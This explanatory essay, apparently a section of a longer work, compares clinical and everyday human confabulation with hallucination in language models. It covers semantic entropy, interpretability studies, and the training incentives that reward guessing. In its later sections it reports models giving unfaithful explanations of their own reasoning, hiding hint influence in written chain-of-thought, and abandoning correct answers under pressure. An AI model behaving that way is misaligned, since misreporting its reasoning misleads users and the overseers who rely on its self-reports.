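Some patients confabulate only when asked a question, while others do it unprompted. In 1901, Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished "confabulation of embarrassment" from a dreamlike, spontaneous kind, as *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (2023) recounts. The usual modern terms, "provoked" and "spontaneous", come from Kopelman in 1987.

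Kopelman thought provoked errors might be a normal response to a weak memory. Remembering always involves some reconstruction, and a faint memory leaves more to reconstruct, so healthy people make similar errors after a long delay. According to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry*, some researchers doubt that the two kinds are distinct. They could be mild and severe degrees of one disorder.

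Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested this on 16 patients with severe amnesia. They measured provoked confabulation by asking patients to recall a list of words and counting the words they added. Healthy people add about one word in the whole test. Spontaneous confabulation is harder to establish, because examiners can never be sure they didn't prompt it. The researchers therefore counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a false story, for example by packing a suitcase for a trip to give a speech to parliament, rather than just talking about the speech. Six of the 16 patients met this criterion.

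Those six did not produce more wrong words than the other ten, as they should have if spontaneous confabulation were just the severe form. The most severe case, a woman of 58, left a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, although all of them were adults. She produced no wrong words, and was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list. Another woman, aged 42, produced 37 wrong words but always knew where she was and never confabulated in conversation. Since each problem can occur without the other, neither can simply be a milder form of the other.

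Schnider and colleagues then tested whether patients confabulate to fill gaps. They mixed 15 ordinary questions with 15 about invented people, places and things, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" Nobody can know the answer to these, so anyone who gives one is filling a gap.

| Group | Invented questions answered, out of 15 (average) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 12 healthy people | 0.8 | 0 to 3 |
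| 5 spontaneous confabulators | 3.2 | 0 to 8 |
| 10 other amnesic patients | 1.1 | 0 to 6 |

The differences were not statistically significant, and nine of the 15 patients answered none of the invented questions. But the spontaneous confabulators' average was four times the healthy group's, and with only five of them, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The questions also concerned general knowledge, whereas confabulation mostly concerns the patient's own life. Someone might admit to never having heard of Princess Lolita and still invent an account of their morning. So the result is evidence against a general urge to fill every gap, but it does not rule out a narrower one.

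The patients who produced more wrong words in the list test also tended to recall more correct words after a delay (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match). Schnider and colleagues suggest that both come from searching a damaged memory harder, so a patient who gives up early makes few errors but also recalls little.

### Memories from the wrong time

Searching harder doesn't explain why the woman went to watch her children. She had once had small children to look after, but the memory no longer applied. Schnider (2003) writes that such stories "always contain elements of true events". Schnider proposes that when a memory irrelevant to the present comes to mind, a healthy brain marks it as irrelevant, and that these patients' brains fail to do so.

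The 1996 experiment tested this with a series of 120 pictures, each shown for two seconds. Eight pictures appeared six times each, and 72 appeared once. For every picture, the patient had to say whether it had already appeared in the series. On average, 20 other pictures separated repeats of a picture, too many for the patient to rely on short-term memory. In this first run, a feeling of familiarity is enough to answer correctly.

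An hour later, the patients saw the same set of pictures, but a different eight came up repeatedly. The researchers told them to forget the first run and report only repeats within the new one. Now every picture could look familiar, so familiarity no longer helped. To answer correctly, a patient had to distinguish "seen a minute ago" from "seen an hour ago". The researchers calculated a score for confusing the two:

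confusion score = (false alarms ÷ correct detections in run 2) − (false alarms ÷ correct detections in run 1)

Suppose a patient correctly detects 30 repeats in each run, with 3 false alarms in the first and 12 in the second. The score is 12/30 − 3/30, or 0.3. Dividing by the number of correct detections adjusts the score for patients who have poor memory overall or say "yes" whenever they are unsure.

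All five spontaneous confabulators who took this test had higher scores than every other amnesic patient and every healthy person, a separation that is rare in studies of brain damage. The confabulators had done no worse than the other amnesic patients in the first run, so they could store the pictures about as well. The scores did not predict how many wrong words a patient produced in the list test, which is further evidence that provoked errors have another cause.

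*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) reviews the later work. One patient, a retired psychiatrist, kept leaving therapy sessions because she believed she had patients to see at the clinic. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files, convinced that she was due in court. The brain damage of 14 such patients overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, toward the back of the underside of the frontal lobes. Healthy people who did repeated runs of the picture task showed activity in the same area.

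Recordings of healthy people's brain waves suggest that the marking happens early. Pictures that were familiar from an earlier run but new in the current one produced a distinctive signal after 200 to 300 milliseconds, while the signals linked to recognizing a picture came at 400 to 600. If so, healthy people don't normally have to work out that a memory is out of date, and patients who lack the signal feel no doubt about it. This would explain why the evidence around them, such as hospital beds and nurses, doesn't correct them. The link with recovery is also persuasive, because patients stopped confabulating and regained their sense of time and place when they could do the picture task again.

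Much of this evidence comes from Schnider's group, and other researchers have proposed other causes. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2016) lists several, including a failure to check memories before voicing them, a disturbed sense of time, a wish to avoid embarrassment, and a bias toward pleasant memories. The cause may differ between patients. *Forms of confabulation* (2012) examined four forms in 29 people with amnesia and found at least partly separate mechanisms, so even in clinical use "confabulation" probably names several disorders.

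### Denying blindness

Some patients confabulate about what is in front of them. In Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain leaves people blind, but they deny it. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, insisted she could see and made up accounts of her surroundings. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 61-year-old man who could recognize objects only by touch. After an operation he said he could see, but he inaccurately described the objects doctors showed him and did not blink when something moved toward his eyes.

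Nobody knows why these patients deny their blindness. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favors the explanation that damage to the connections between brain areas stops other regions from receiving the information that sight has failed. The patients describe what they claim to see rather than what they remember, so their statements don't fit easily under any definition of confabulation based on memory.

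### Reasons for a choice

People can also confabulate about why they did something. The best-known evidence comes from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech, and each half controls the hand on the opposite side of the body and receives what appears on that side of the visual field. After the operation, an experimenter can show something to one half without the information reaching the other.

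In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenage patient, known as P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, presumably for the snow. When they asked why, he replied at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled speech had information about the claw and the shovel but not the snow, and his explanation connected the claw and the shovel.

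The case is convincing because the experimenters knew the real cause of the choice. But few people have had the operation, and those few also have a history of severe epilepsy. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to get the same kind of evidence from healthy people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the cards, handed the participant the rejected photograph, and asked why they had chosen it.

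The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Even on a generous count, interviews afterward raised the total to at most 26%. Participants noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Most participants explained the choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, which could not have been their original reasons. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding. Independent raters found the explanations after a swap as confident, detailed and emotional as those for genuine choices.

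An earlier version of the experiment makes inattention a less likely explanation. In that version, 18 people chose between men's faces on a screen while a device tracked their eyes. They looked at the faces both before and after choosing, but still missed 63% of the swaps.

Johansson and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that, if explanations of real and swapped choices look alike, people make up many of their reasons for real choices too. The experiment can't establish this, because a true explanation and an invented one could easily sound the same. But it shows that a fluent, confident reason is poor evidence that the speaker has access to the real one. Participants also overestimated their own access. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had switched the faces.

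### John Dean's testimony

Errors in healthy people's memories are harder to study outside the laboratory, because there is rarely a record to check the memories against. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) examines an exception from the Watergate scandal. In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, gave a Senate committee a 245-page statement recounting dozens of meetings. His recall was so detailed that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then learned that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in the Oval Office. Neisser compared Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with transcripts of the tapes.

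The earlier meeting took place on September 15, 1972, when a grand jury had charged only seven people, none of them senior, over the Watergate break-in. Dean testified that Nixon began by asking him to sit down, told him he had done a good job, and was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean also said he had warned that the cover-up might unravel. In the transcript, Nixon's opening remarks include none of this, and Dean gives no such warning and predicts that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did praise him later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean did not recall that striking phrase.

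Dean remembered the first hour of the meeting of March 21, 1973, much better. In that hour he told Nixon there was a cancer close to the presidency. He had prepared it as a report and done most of the talking. But he hardly mentioned the rest of the meeting. Nixon had repeatedly said that day that he could get a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered this but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier, and said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair to say it.

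Neisser thinks Dean was trying to tell the truth, since the real conversations were as damaging to Nixon as the ones he described. Dean was also right about the main facts, that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew of it and wanted it to succeed. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for a memory that seems to be of one episode but combines what many similar episodes had in common. Most of Dean's other errors made him seem more central or more far-sighted than he had been.

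Close questioning didn't reliably expose the errors. When Senator Howard Baker pressed for exact words, Dean at first admitted that he couldn't recall one of Nixon's remarks. When pressed further, he vouched for others and insisted that he had told Nixon the matter had been "contained", a word that doesn't appear in the transcript. Neisser suspects that Dean reconstructed more than most people would because he was ambitious and under great pressure. The evidence comes from one witness and two conversations, which is too little to show how common such errors are.

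### Words that were never on the list

A laboratory method can produce false memories in most people within minutes. An experimenter reads out a list of related words, such as bed, rest, awake, tired and dream, but leaves out the word that connects them, "sleep". Many people later recall hearing it. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived the method in 1995, found that students recalled the missing word 40% of the time in one experiment, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of the list, and 55% of the time in another.

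*True and False DRM Memories* describes an experiment in which a man's voice read half of the words and a woman's voice read the other half. Participants could attribute the missing word to one of the voices, though neither had read it, so these people are not just guessing from a vague sense of familiarity.

Brain scans might reveal a difference between true and false memories that people can't feel. In *Can medial temporal lobe regions distinguish true from false?*, Cabeza and colleagues (2001) showed 12 healthy young adults a video of two speakers reading lists of related words. They then scanned them during a recognition test with words from the lists, related words that had not been read out, and unrelated new words. The hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, was about as active for the related words that had not been read out as for the words from the lists. A neighboring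 area, the parahippocampal gyrus, was more active for the words from the lists, perhaps because participants had seen and heard someone say them.

Other studies have found similar sensory traces. *False memories in forensic psychology* (2024) describes an early study in which a brain area linked to hearing was more active when people recognized words they had heard than when they falsely recognized words they had not. But such differences are not dependable. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (2020) reports heavy overlap between brain activity for true and false memories, and mixed support for the idea that true ones reactivate more sensory detail. These results are also averages over many words and several people, and fall far short of showing whether a particular memory is true. A person who falsely remembers a word may have some faint information that the memory is false, but evidently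 not enough to prevent the error.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Researchers disagree about whether to call all of this confabulation. On the narrow view, confabulation is a symptom of brain damage. Schnider and colleagues quote the psychiatrist Nathaniel Berlyne's 1972 definition, which requires a falsified memory, clear consciousness and amnesia with a physical cause. C easily meets this definition, but Dean and the students who studied word lists don't, because they had no amnesia. Patients with Anton's syndrome don't meet it either, because their false claims are about what they see.

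The broad view defines confabulation by how well founded the claim is, and doesn't require memory loss or brain damage. In *Brain Fiction* (2005), the philosopher William Hirstein proposed that people confabulate when they confidently believe and state something for which they have poor grounds, and don't know that the grounds are poor although they should. This covers the patient who says he can see, the boy with the shovel and probably the people in the card trick. Without the word "should", the definition would include almost any honest mistake, but it is hard to say whether someone should have noticed a clever card trick.

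The narrow definition is useful to a doctor because it separates patients who act on false memories, and who may need a scan and constant supervision, from students who recall "sleep". It is less useful for explaining the errors, because Berlyne's definition groups two disorders with apparently different causes and excludes healthy people whose errors may arise in much the same way as provoked confabulations. The broad definition is therefore better for comparing errors, and only it could extend to a chatbot.

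The definitions assume that confabulations are false, which may be wrong. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that a confabulation can be accurate. C said that it was December when it was August. If he had arrived in hospital four months later, the same answer would have been right, but only by luck. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch, in his 1995 chapter *Confabulation*, calls confabulation "honest lying" and notes that the stories are often coherent and commonplace, so a listener who doesn't know the facts may not spot them.

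Five features recur in these accounts, though few cases clearly have all of them:

- False: what the person says is untrue, apart from Bernecker's lucky hits.
- Sincere: the person believes it and is not trying to deceive anyone.
- Ill-grounded: the belief doesn't rest on a relevant memory, perception or reason, even if it contains pieces of real ones.
- Filling a gap: the claim takes the place of something missing, although patients who act on old memories may have the wrong memory in mind rather than none.
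- Resistant to doubt: contrary evidence doesn't easily change the person's mind. This is strong in Anton's syndrome and weak in the card trick, where most people accepted the truth once they heard it, if with some surprise.

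## Whether models make things up the way people do

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, says that chatbots confabulate much as people do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks for about thirty years, answers that similar errors can have different causes. The false outputs alone can't settle the question, because different processes could produce the same sentence. Better evidence comes from repeating questions, looking inside models, and checking their explanations of their own answers.

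### Hinton, Marcus and a chicken named Henrietta

Hinton said on the science program StarTalk (2026) that events change the strengths of the connections between brain cells, and that remembering means using those connections to construct something like the event, rather than opening a stored file as a computer might. A memory of this morning will be close to what happened, but a memory from years ago will be plausible with some details wrong, and the person may be as sure of those details as of the rest. His example was John Dean, whose sincere descriptions of Oval Office conversations differ from the tapes. Hinton said that a chatbot also constructs its answer when someone asks, because it has no stored strings of words. He concluded that confabulating makes chatbots "much more like people, not less like people".

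Hinton uses "confabulation" broadly, for ordinary misremembering as well as the symptom of brain damage. In a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, he called it "a signature of human memory" and added that people usually confabulate more or less correctly.

Later that year, in a talk in Toronto, Hinton used Marcus as an example of a person confabulating. Marcus had described the output of language models as pastiche, a kind of cutting and pasting. Hinton said the models store numerical weights rather than text, so Marcus was making up an account of how they work.

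In reply, Gary Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, described how ChatGPT had falsely stated that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He suspects that the program mixed up scraps of text, because an illustrator named Gary Oswalt worked on a book called "Henrietta Gets a Nest". Healthy people forget where they put their car keys, but in his view they "rarely make things up wholesale". He also cites a general lesson of cognitive psychology, that many different mechanisms can produce the same error.

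Hinton and Marcus disagree less than they seem to about how networks store text. Marcus accepts that a network holds no literal copies of its training text and says that "pastiche" was an analogy. But he adds that a network can sometimes rebuild long passages almost word for word, and cites about a hundred examples from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. That is a fair correction to Hinton, but it doesn't distinguish models from people, who can also recite poems without storing literal copies of them.

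The chicken is weaker evidence than it seems that models make things up differently from people. Marcus makes an exception for disorders such as schizophrenia, but clinical confabulation is also a disorder. Kopelman's patient C, for example, claimed that a brother who visited every week had emigrated. People also recombine real details, as Dean did when he moved Nixon's remark about a million dollars from one meeting to another. Henrietta is odd because, if Marcus has guessed her origin correctly, the model combined details from the lives of two strangers with the same first name. A healthy person who knew nothing about Marcus's pets would normally say so.

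Another of Marcus's examples has a closer human counterpart. *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* describes an AI-written biography of the American actor Harry Shearer, who played the bassist Derek Smalls in "This Is Spinal Tap". The biography called Shearer British and gave the bassist's name as David Stanhill. Marcus attributes "British" to association, because many entertainers in the training text are British and so the word often appears near words like those that describe Shearer. Something similar happens when people falsely remember hearing "sleep" in a list of related words. In both cases, an association that is usually useful adds a detail that was never there. Marcus offers this explanation as evidence of a difference between models and people, but it gives Hinton some support.

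But Hinton's inference also has a gap, because brains and networks may both construct answers from connection strengths and still do it in different ways. Marcus encountered this problem in his doctoral research on how children learn the past tense, described in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*. Children say "breaked" and "goed". Early neural networks made the same kind of mistake, and some researchers took this as a sign that networks learned as children do. In transcripts of real conversations, however, children were right 96% of the time. The networks' answers also depended heavily on whether a new verb resembled one they had been trained on, while people add "-ed" to almost anything, including the surname Gorbachev. Those networks were tiny by current standards, so their limits are weak evidence about today's models, but it is still useful to compare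 when errors occur as well as what they look like.

In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus lists several reasons why people say false things, including lying, misremembering, not thinking and taking drugs, but he attributes all the errors of language models to one process of reconstructing likely words without checking facts. That was a reasonable description of early chatbots, but many current systems look things up and revise a draft before answering. The experiments also suggest that even a single model makes more than one kind of error.

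### Asking the same question ten times

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, did more than any other experiment to give "confabulation" a technical meaning. They call an answer a confabulation if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed used to generate it. For example, when a model was given identical instructions and asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the correct mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

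Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation leaves out several other errors. A model may repeat a common misconception from its training data every time. It may give a false answer in pursuit of a reward, or make the same reasoning mistake whenever it faces a certain kind of problem. They think that calling all of these "hallucination" is unhelpful because the mechanisms differ.

To detect arbitrary answers, they measure semantic entropy, which is low when a model's answers agree in meaning and high when they don't. It takes four steps:

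1. Ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature that lets the answers vary. The original method used ten answers.
2. Put answers with the same meaning in one group. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. "Paris" and "a city in France" don't, because a city in France might be Lyon. Another language model makes these judgments.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers, written p.
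4. Multiply each share by its negative natural logarithm and add up the results. In symbols, semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p. The unit is the nat.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened, and the answers fall into four groups:

| Answer | Times given | Share p | −ln p | p × (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 1914 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 1921 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
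| 1908 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | | 1.28 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.28 nats. If all ten answers had been 1912, it would be zero, and ten different years would give the maximum for ten answers, about 2.30. Without grouping, "1912" and "The bridge opened in 1912" would count as a disagreement. This simple version counts answers, while a fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave to its words.

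Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of model and question set, covering trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic among other subjects. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 by chance and 1 for a perfect method. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and entropy without the grouping averaged 0.69. Semantic entropy can therefore help people decide which answers to check, but it misses many errors.

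Semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes consistently. If the bridge opened in 1914 and the model answers 1912 all ten times, the entropy is zero and the wrong date looks as safe as a right one. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical use because it needs no retraining and works with different models. Such a gate could hold back a dose that varies between answers, but it would pass a wrong dose that the model gives every time.

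The score also applies to the question, not to any one answer. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes the task as separating prompts that are likely to produce false outputs from prompts that aren't. In the bridge example, the three answers of 1914 may be right, but they get the same high score as the seven wrong ones. A request to name any city in France would produce high entropy but no errors.

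Asking every question ten times takes a lot of computation, and later researchers have mostly tried to reduce it. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) introduced a statistical estimate that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) introduced a score that needs only one answer. It measures the model's uncertainty about each successive piece of text, then combines the average with the highest value. Across eight question sets and ten models, this did about as well as methods that use repeated answers, with no statistically detectable difference. So at least some of the instability can already be measured in the probabilities while the model writes its first answer.

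This technical meaning fits the patients poorly. Schnider's retired psychiatrist kept leaving therapy, each time because she believed she had patients to see at the clinic. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers as a sign that a model has no stable underlying belief. The psychiatrist's belief was stable, so the most disabling clinical confabulations would not count as confabulations under Farquhar's test. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist under rewording, which fits the patients better in that respect.

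The title of their paper also includes "semantic illusion", a term from psychology. In a well-known example, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many know that it was Noah but don't use that knowledge, and answer "two". Nobody would call this confabulation, and a chatbot that answers correctly under one wording and wrongly under another may be failing in a similar way.

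### Familiar names and unfamiliar ones

To produce each piece of text, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, and several groups have found that these numbers differ between true and false answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2023 work by Slobodkin and colleagues, who gave models questions that had no answer. The intermediate numbers contained signs that a question was unanswerable, even when the model answered it anyway.

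*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen et al., 2024) describes a probe, a simple formula that takes a model's internal numbers as input. It was trained to predict how much the model's answers to a question would vary, without the need to generate ten answers and compare them. On Llama 2, it detected errors better than a probe trained directly to predict whether an answer was correct, but not as well as methods that need about ten times as much computation. This suggests that uncertainty is easier to detect from a model's internal numbers than error is. That makes sense, because there is no reason to expect a model to process a false claim it has learned differently from a true one.

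A probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer, so to show that the information matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Javier Ferrando and colleagues did this in 2024 with Google's Gemma 2 models, using the names of athletes, films, songs and cities. They found one internal pattern that was active when the model had facts about a name and another that was active when it had none. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model refuse questions about famous names, while strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

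In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked out more of the mechanism by studying Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays, and asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the model had no facts about. A group of internal patterns that lead the model to say it can't answer is active by default. When a familiar name appears, patterns that respond to known people suppress that default, and the model answers "basketball". For Batkin the default stays on, and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the known-person patterns for Batkin, the model said, fairly consistently, that he plays chess.

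The same mechanism may explain false outputs that nobody has induced. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous 2012 paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Anthropic's researchers think Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the model's default refusal to answer, even though the model couldn't reliably connect the name with a paper. If so, false answers are most likely for people and subjects that are moderately well known, because unfamiliar names are more likely to trigger a refusal.

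This evidence is strong for the cases examined, since the researchers changed the mechanism and got the predicted errors. It is less certain how far the evidence generalizes, because Anthropic reported that its tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model. The default response must also come largely from post-training, since pretraining mostly rewards continuing the text.

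In both the model and the patients who failed Schnider's picture test, familiarity stands in for something more specific. But in Schnider's account, the patients' brains fail to send a signal that suppresses irrelevant memories, while in the model a signal that suppresses caution arrives when it shouldn't. The patients' problem also concerns time, which plays no part in the Karpathy example.

Evidence from people suggests that an internal sign of ignorance doesn't make a model's confident answer less like confabulation and more like lying. Brain scans by Cabeza and colleagues showed a difference between true and false memories, yet people still mistook the false ones for true. A signal that a probe can find in a model may likewise have no effect on its answer.

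### Whether false outputs read like stories

Clinical confabulations are often small, coherent stories, such as the one about the lawyer who is due in court and can't find her files. Sui, Duede and colleagues looked for the same tendency in language models. They took responses that other researchers had labeled as accurate or hallucinated, and automatically scored each for how much it resembled a story and how well it held together. The hallucinated responses scored higher on both. Sui and colleagues argue that people also use stories to make sense of things, and that a model's tendency to confabulate may be closely tied to its ability to write coherent prose.

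The study's false responses were partly artificial. In HaluEval, one of the collections, ChatGPT wrote them after researchers told it to produce plausible falsehoods. A model following such an instruction may well write something more elaborate than a model that makes a mistake. The accurate responses also had less room for a story, because they had to keep to a source. And many of the errors that trouble users, such as a wrong date or a made-up page number, have no narrative. The study gives some reason to think that coherence and falsehood can go together in models, as they can in patients, but it doesn't show that a drive toward coherence causes the falsehoods.

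### Models' reasons for their own answers

In the 2005 card trick, people explained choices they hadn't made. Researchers can run cleaner experiments of this kind on a model, because they control all of its input and can sometimes follow what it computes.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one set of patterns estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model gave a false explanation. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. Its training text contains many explanations of that method, but none of the method the network had developed for itself.

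This closely resembles the split-brain patient's remark about the chicken shed, which gave a sensible reason that wasn't the real one. The arithmetic example also shows that a model can give a false explanation for a correct answer, which a count of wrong answers would not include.

An easier method is to add something to the prompt that should influence the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude several worked multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always (A), followed by a new question. The models chose (A) more often than they otherwise would have, but they justified the answer on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. The researchers also tried suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt. Such changes lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points,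 and the models again gave reasons for the wrong answer.

Developers have since built reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether this working reveals what influenced the answer by slipping hints into questions, such as a statement that a professor favored a particular option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Written reasoning was clearly a poor guide to what had influenced those two models, though current models may do better or worse.

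A model can also give a false reason because it states its answer first. Muru Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models whether certain large numbers were prime, choosing only numbers that were. The models usually answered before explaining, and when they wrongly said "no", they justified it with two factors that didn't multiply to the number. Yet when the researchers presented such claims separately, across this and two other kinds of problem, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could often recognize a false claim, but after they had given the wrong answer, a false claim was the likeliest continuation.

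The closest equivalent to the card trick is an experiment that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025. Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence about a crooked painting, asked what word came to mind, and wrote in the unrelated answer "bread" as if the model had produced it. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually answered that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the procedure, but added the internal pattern for bread to the model's computations at a point before the answer. This made the model more likely to answer that it had meant to say the word, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

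So the models did better without the added pattern than most people did in the card trick. But the models had an easier task, because "bread" is a bizarre response to a crooked painting, whereas the participants received another woman's face that they might easily have chosen. The effect of the added pattern is more important, because it suggests that the model's first denial depended partly on its earlier internal state, and not just on whether the word looked out of place. Models may therefore have some real but narrow and unreliable access to the causes of their answers, as people also appear to have.

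### How the five human features apply to models

The human cases had five recurring features: the claims were false, sincere, ill-grounded, meant to fill a gap, and resistant to doubt. Models also make false claims, and Bernecker's exception for confabulations that happen to be accurate applies to them too. If a model's answer varies between two protein targets, it names the right one by luck. Anyone can measure that luck by asking the model nine more times, which can't be done with a patient.

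**Sincerity** requires that a speaker has no aim to deceive and believes the claim. The models in the experiments on names had no evident aim to deceive anyone, so they meet the first condition, at least for ordinary factual errors. The second is unproven. Zhang's result counts somewhat against it, because a person who believes that a number has certain factors doesn't usually reject them a minute later when asked about them separately. It is also hard to call an answer a belief if it changes each time the model is sampled. An error that a model repeats however the question is worded, and relies on in other answers, would be a better candidate for a belief.

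Models' false claims most closely resemble human confabulations in being **ill-grounded**. The familiarity of Karpathy's name was no basis for naming a particular paper. Hirstein's condition is that the speaker should have known the grounds were poor. This is fairly easy to apply to a model with a measurable internal sign that it lacks the information, since developers can train it to abstain when that sign is present.

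Models seem to fill gaps more readily than patients do. Most of Schnider's amnesic patients answered none of the questions about invented people and things. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar gave Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model prompts designed to draw out confabulation. Some contained a false assumption, some required more precision than the facts allowed, and some were meant to plant a false memory. Three cognitive science students judged 359 of the 608 responses, or 59%, to be confabulated. The share was higher for prompts with no earlier conversation.

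The 59% doesn't measure how often models make things up in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts to provoke errors, and one small model can't represent all models. The students also had some difficulty telling the categories apart, and the test differed from Schnider's. Putting Schnider's questions to current models would be a natural next step, but Princess Lolita has been in print since 1996 and may be in their training data, so researchers would have to invent new people to ask about.

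Gap-filling also does not describe every false output, since a model that repeats a popular myth or swaps two names in a document is not filling a gap.

Chatbots often show little **resistance to doubt**, unlike patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) let ten models answer a question and then asked, in effect, "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17% because they abandoned so many right answers. Suggestibility, one of the human categories that Berberette and colleagues proposed for model errors, describes this better than confabulation does. Developers have worked on the problem since these models were tested.

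A correction may not last, though. When a user points out an error, the correction becomes part of the text the model continues from, but the model's weights do not change. The same question in a new conversation can produce the same wrong answer, unless the system saves notes or the developers retrain the model. In that respect, the chatbot is more like someone with amnesia than someone defending a false belief.

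The comparison with amnesia is also limited, because patients confabulate mostly about themselves, while most of the chatbot errors that users complain about concern the outside world. The false dates, titles and citations are therefore more like the mistakes of a healthy person who won't leave a blank on a quiz. The split-brain patients are the best parallel for what models write about their own reasoning.

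## Why models guess, and whether the rate can reach zero

Much of the guessing comes from how developers train and grade models. Pretraining leads a model to produce false statements even if all of its training text is true, and guessing then earns a higher average score on ordinary tests than answering "I don't know". The rate of false statements can reach zero, because a model that always abstains never makes one, although several theorems seem to show that false outputs are inevitable. It is harder to lower the rate without losing useful answers.

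### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked what would happen if the training text had no errors and the world never changed. They considered arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write sentences about such facts, so a model that predicts text well should give some probability to new ones. But if the model makes up a new one, it will almost certainly be false.

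Their result is about calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, calibration means roughly that the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models toward this, because a model that gave some group of statements too much probability could improve its training score by giving them less.

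A calibrated model must therefore leave some probability for statements that weren't in its training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%.

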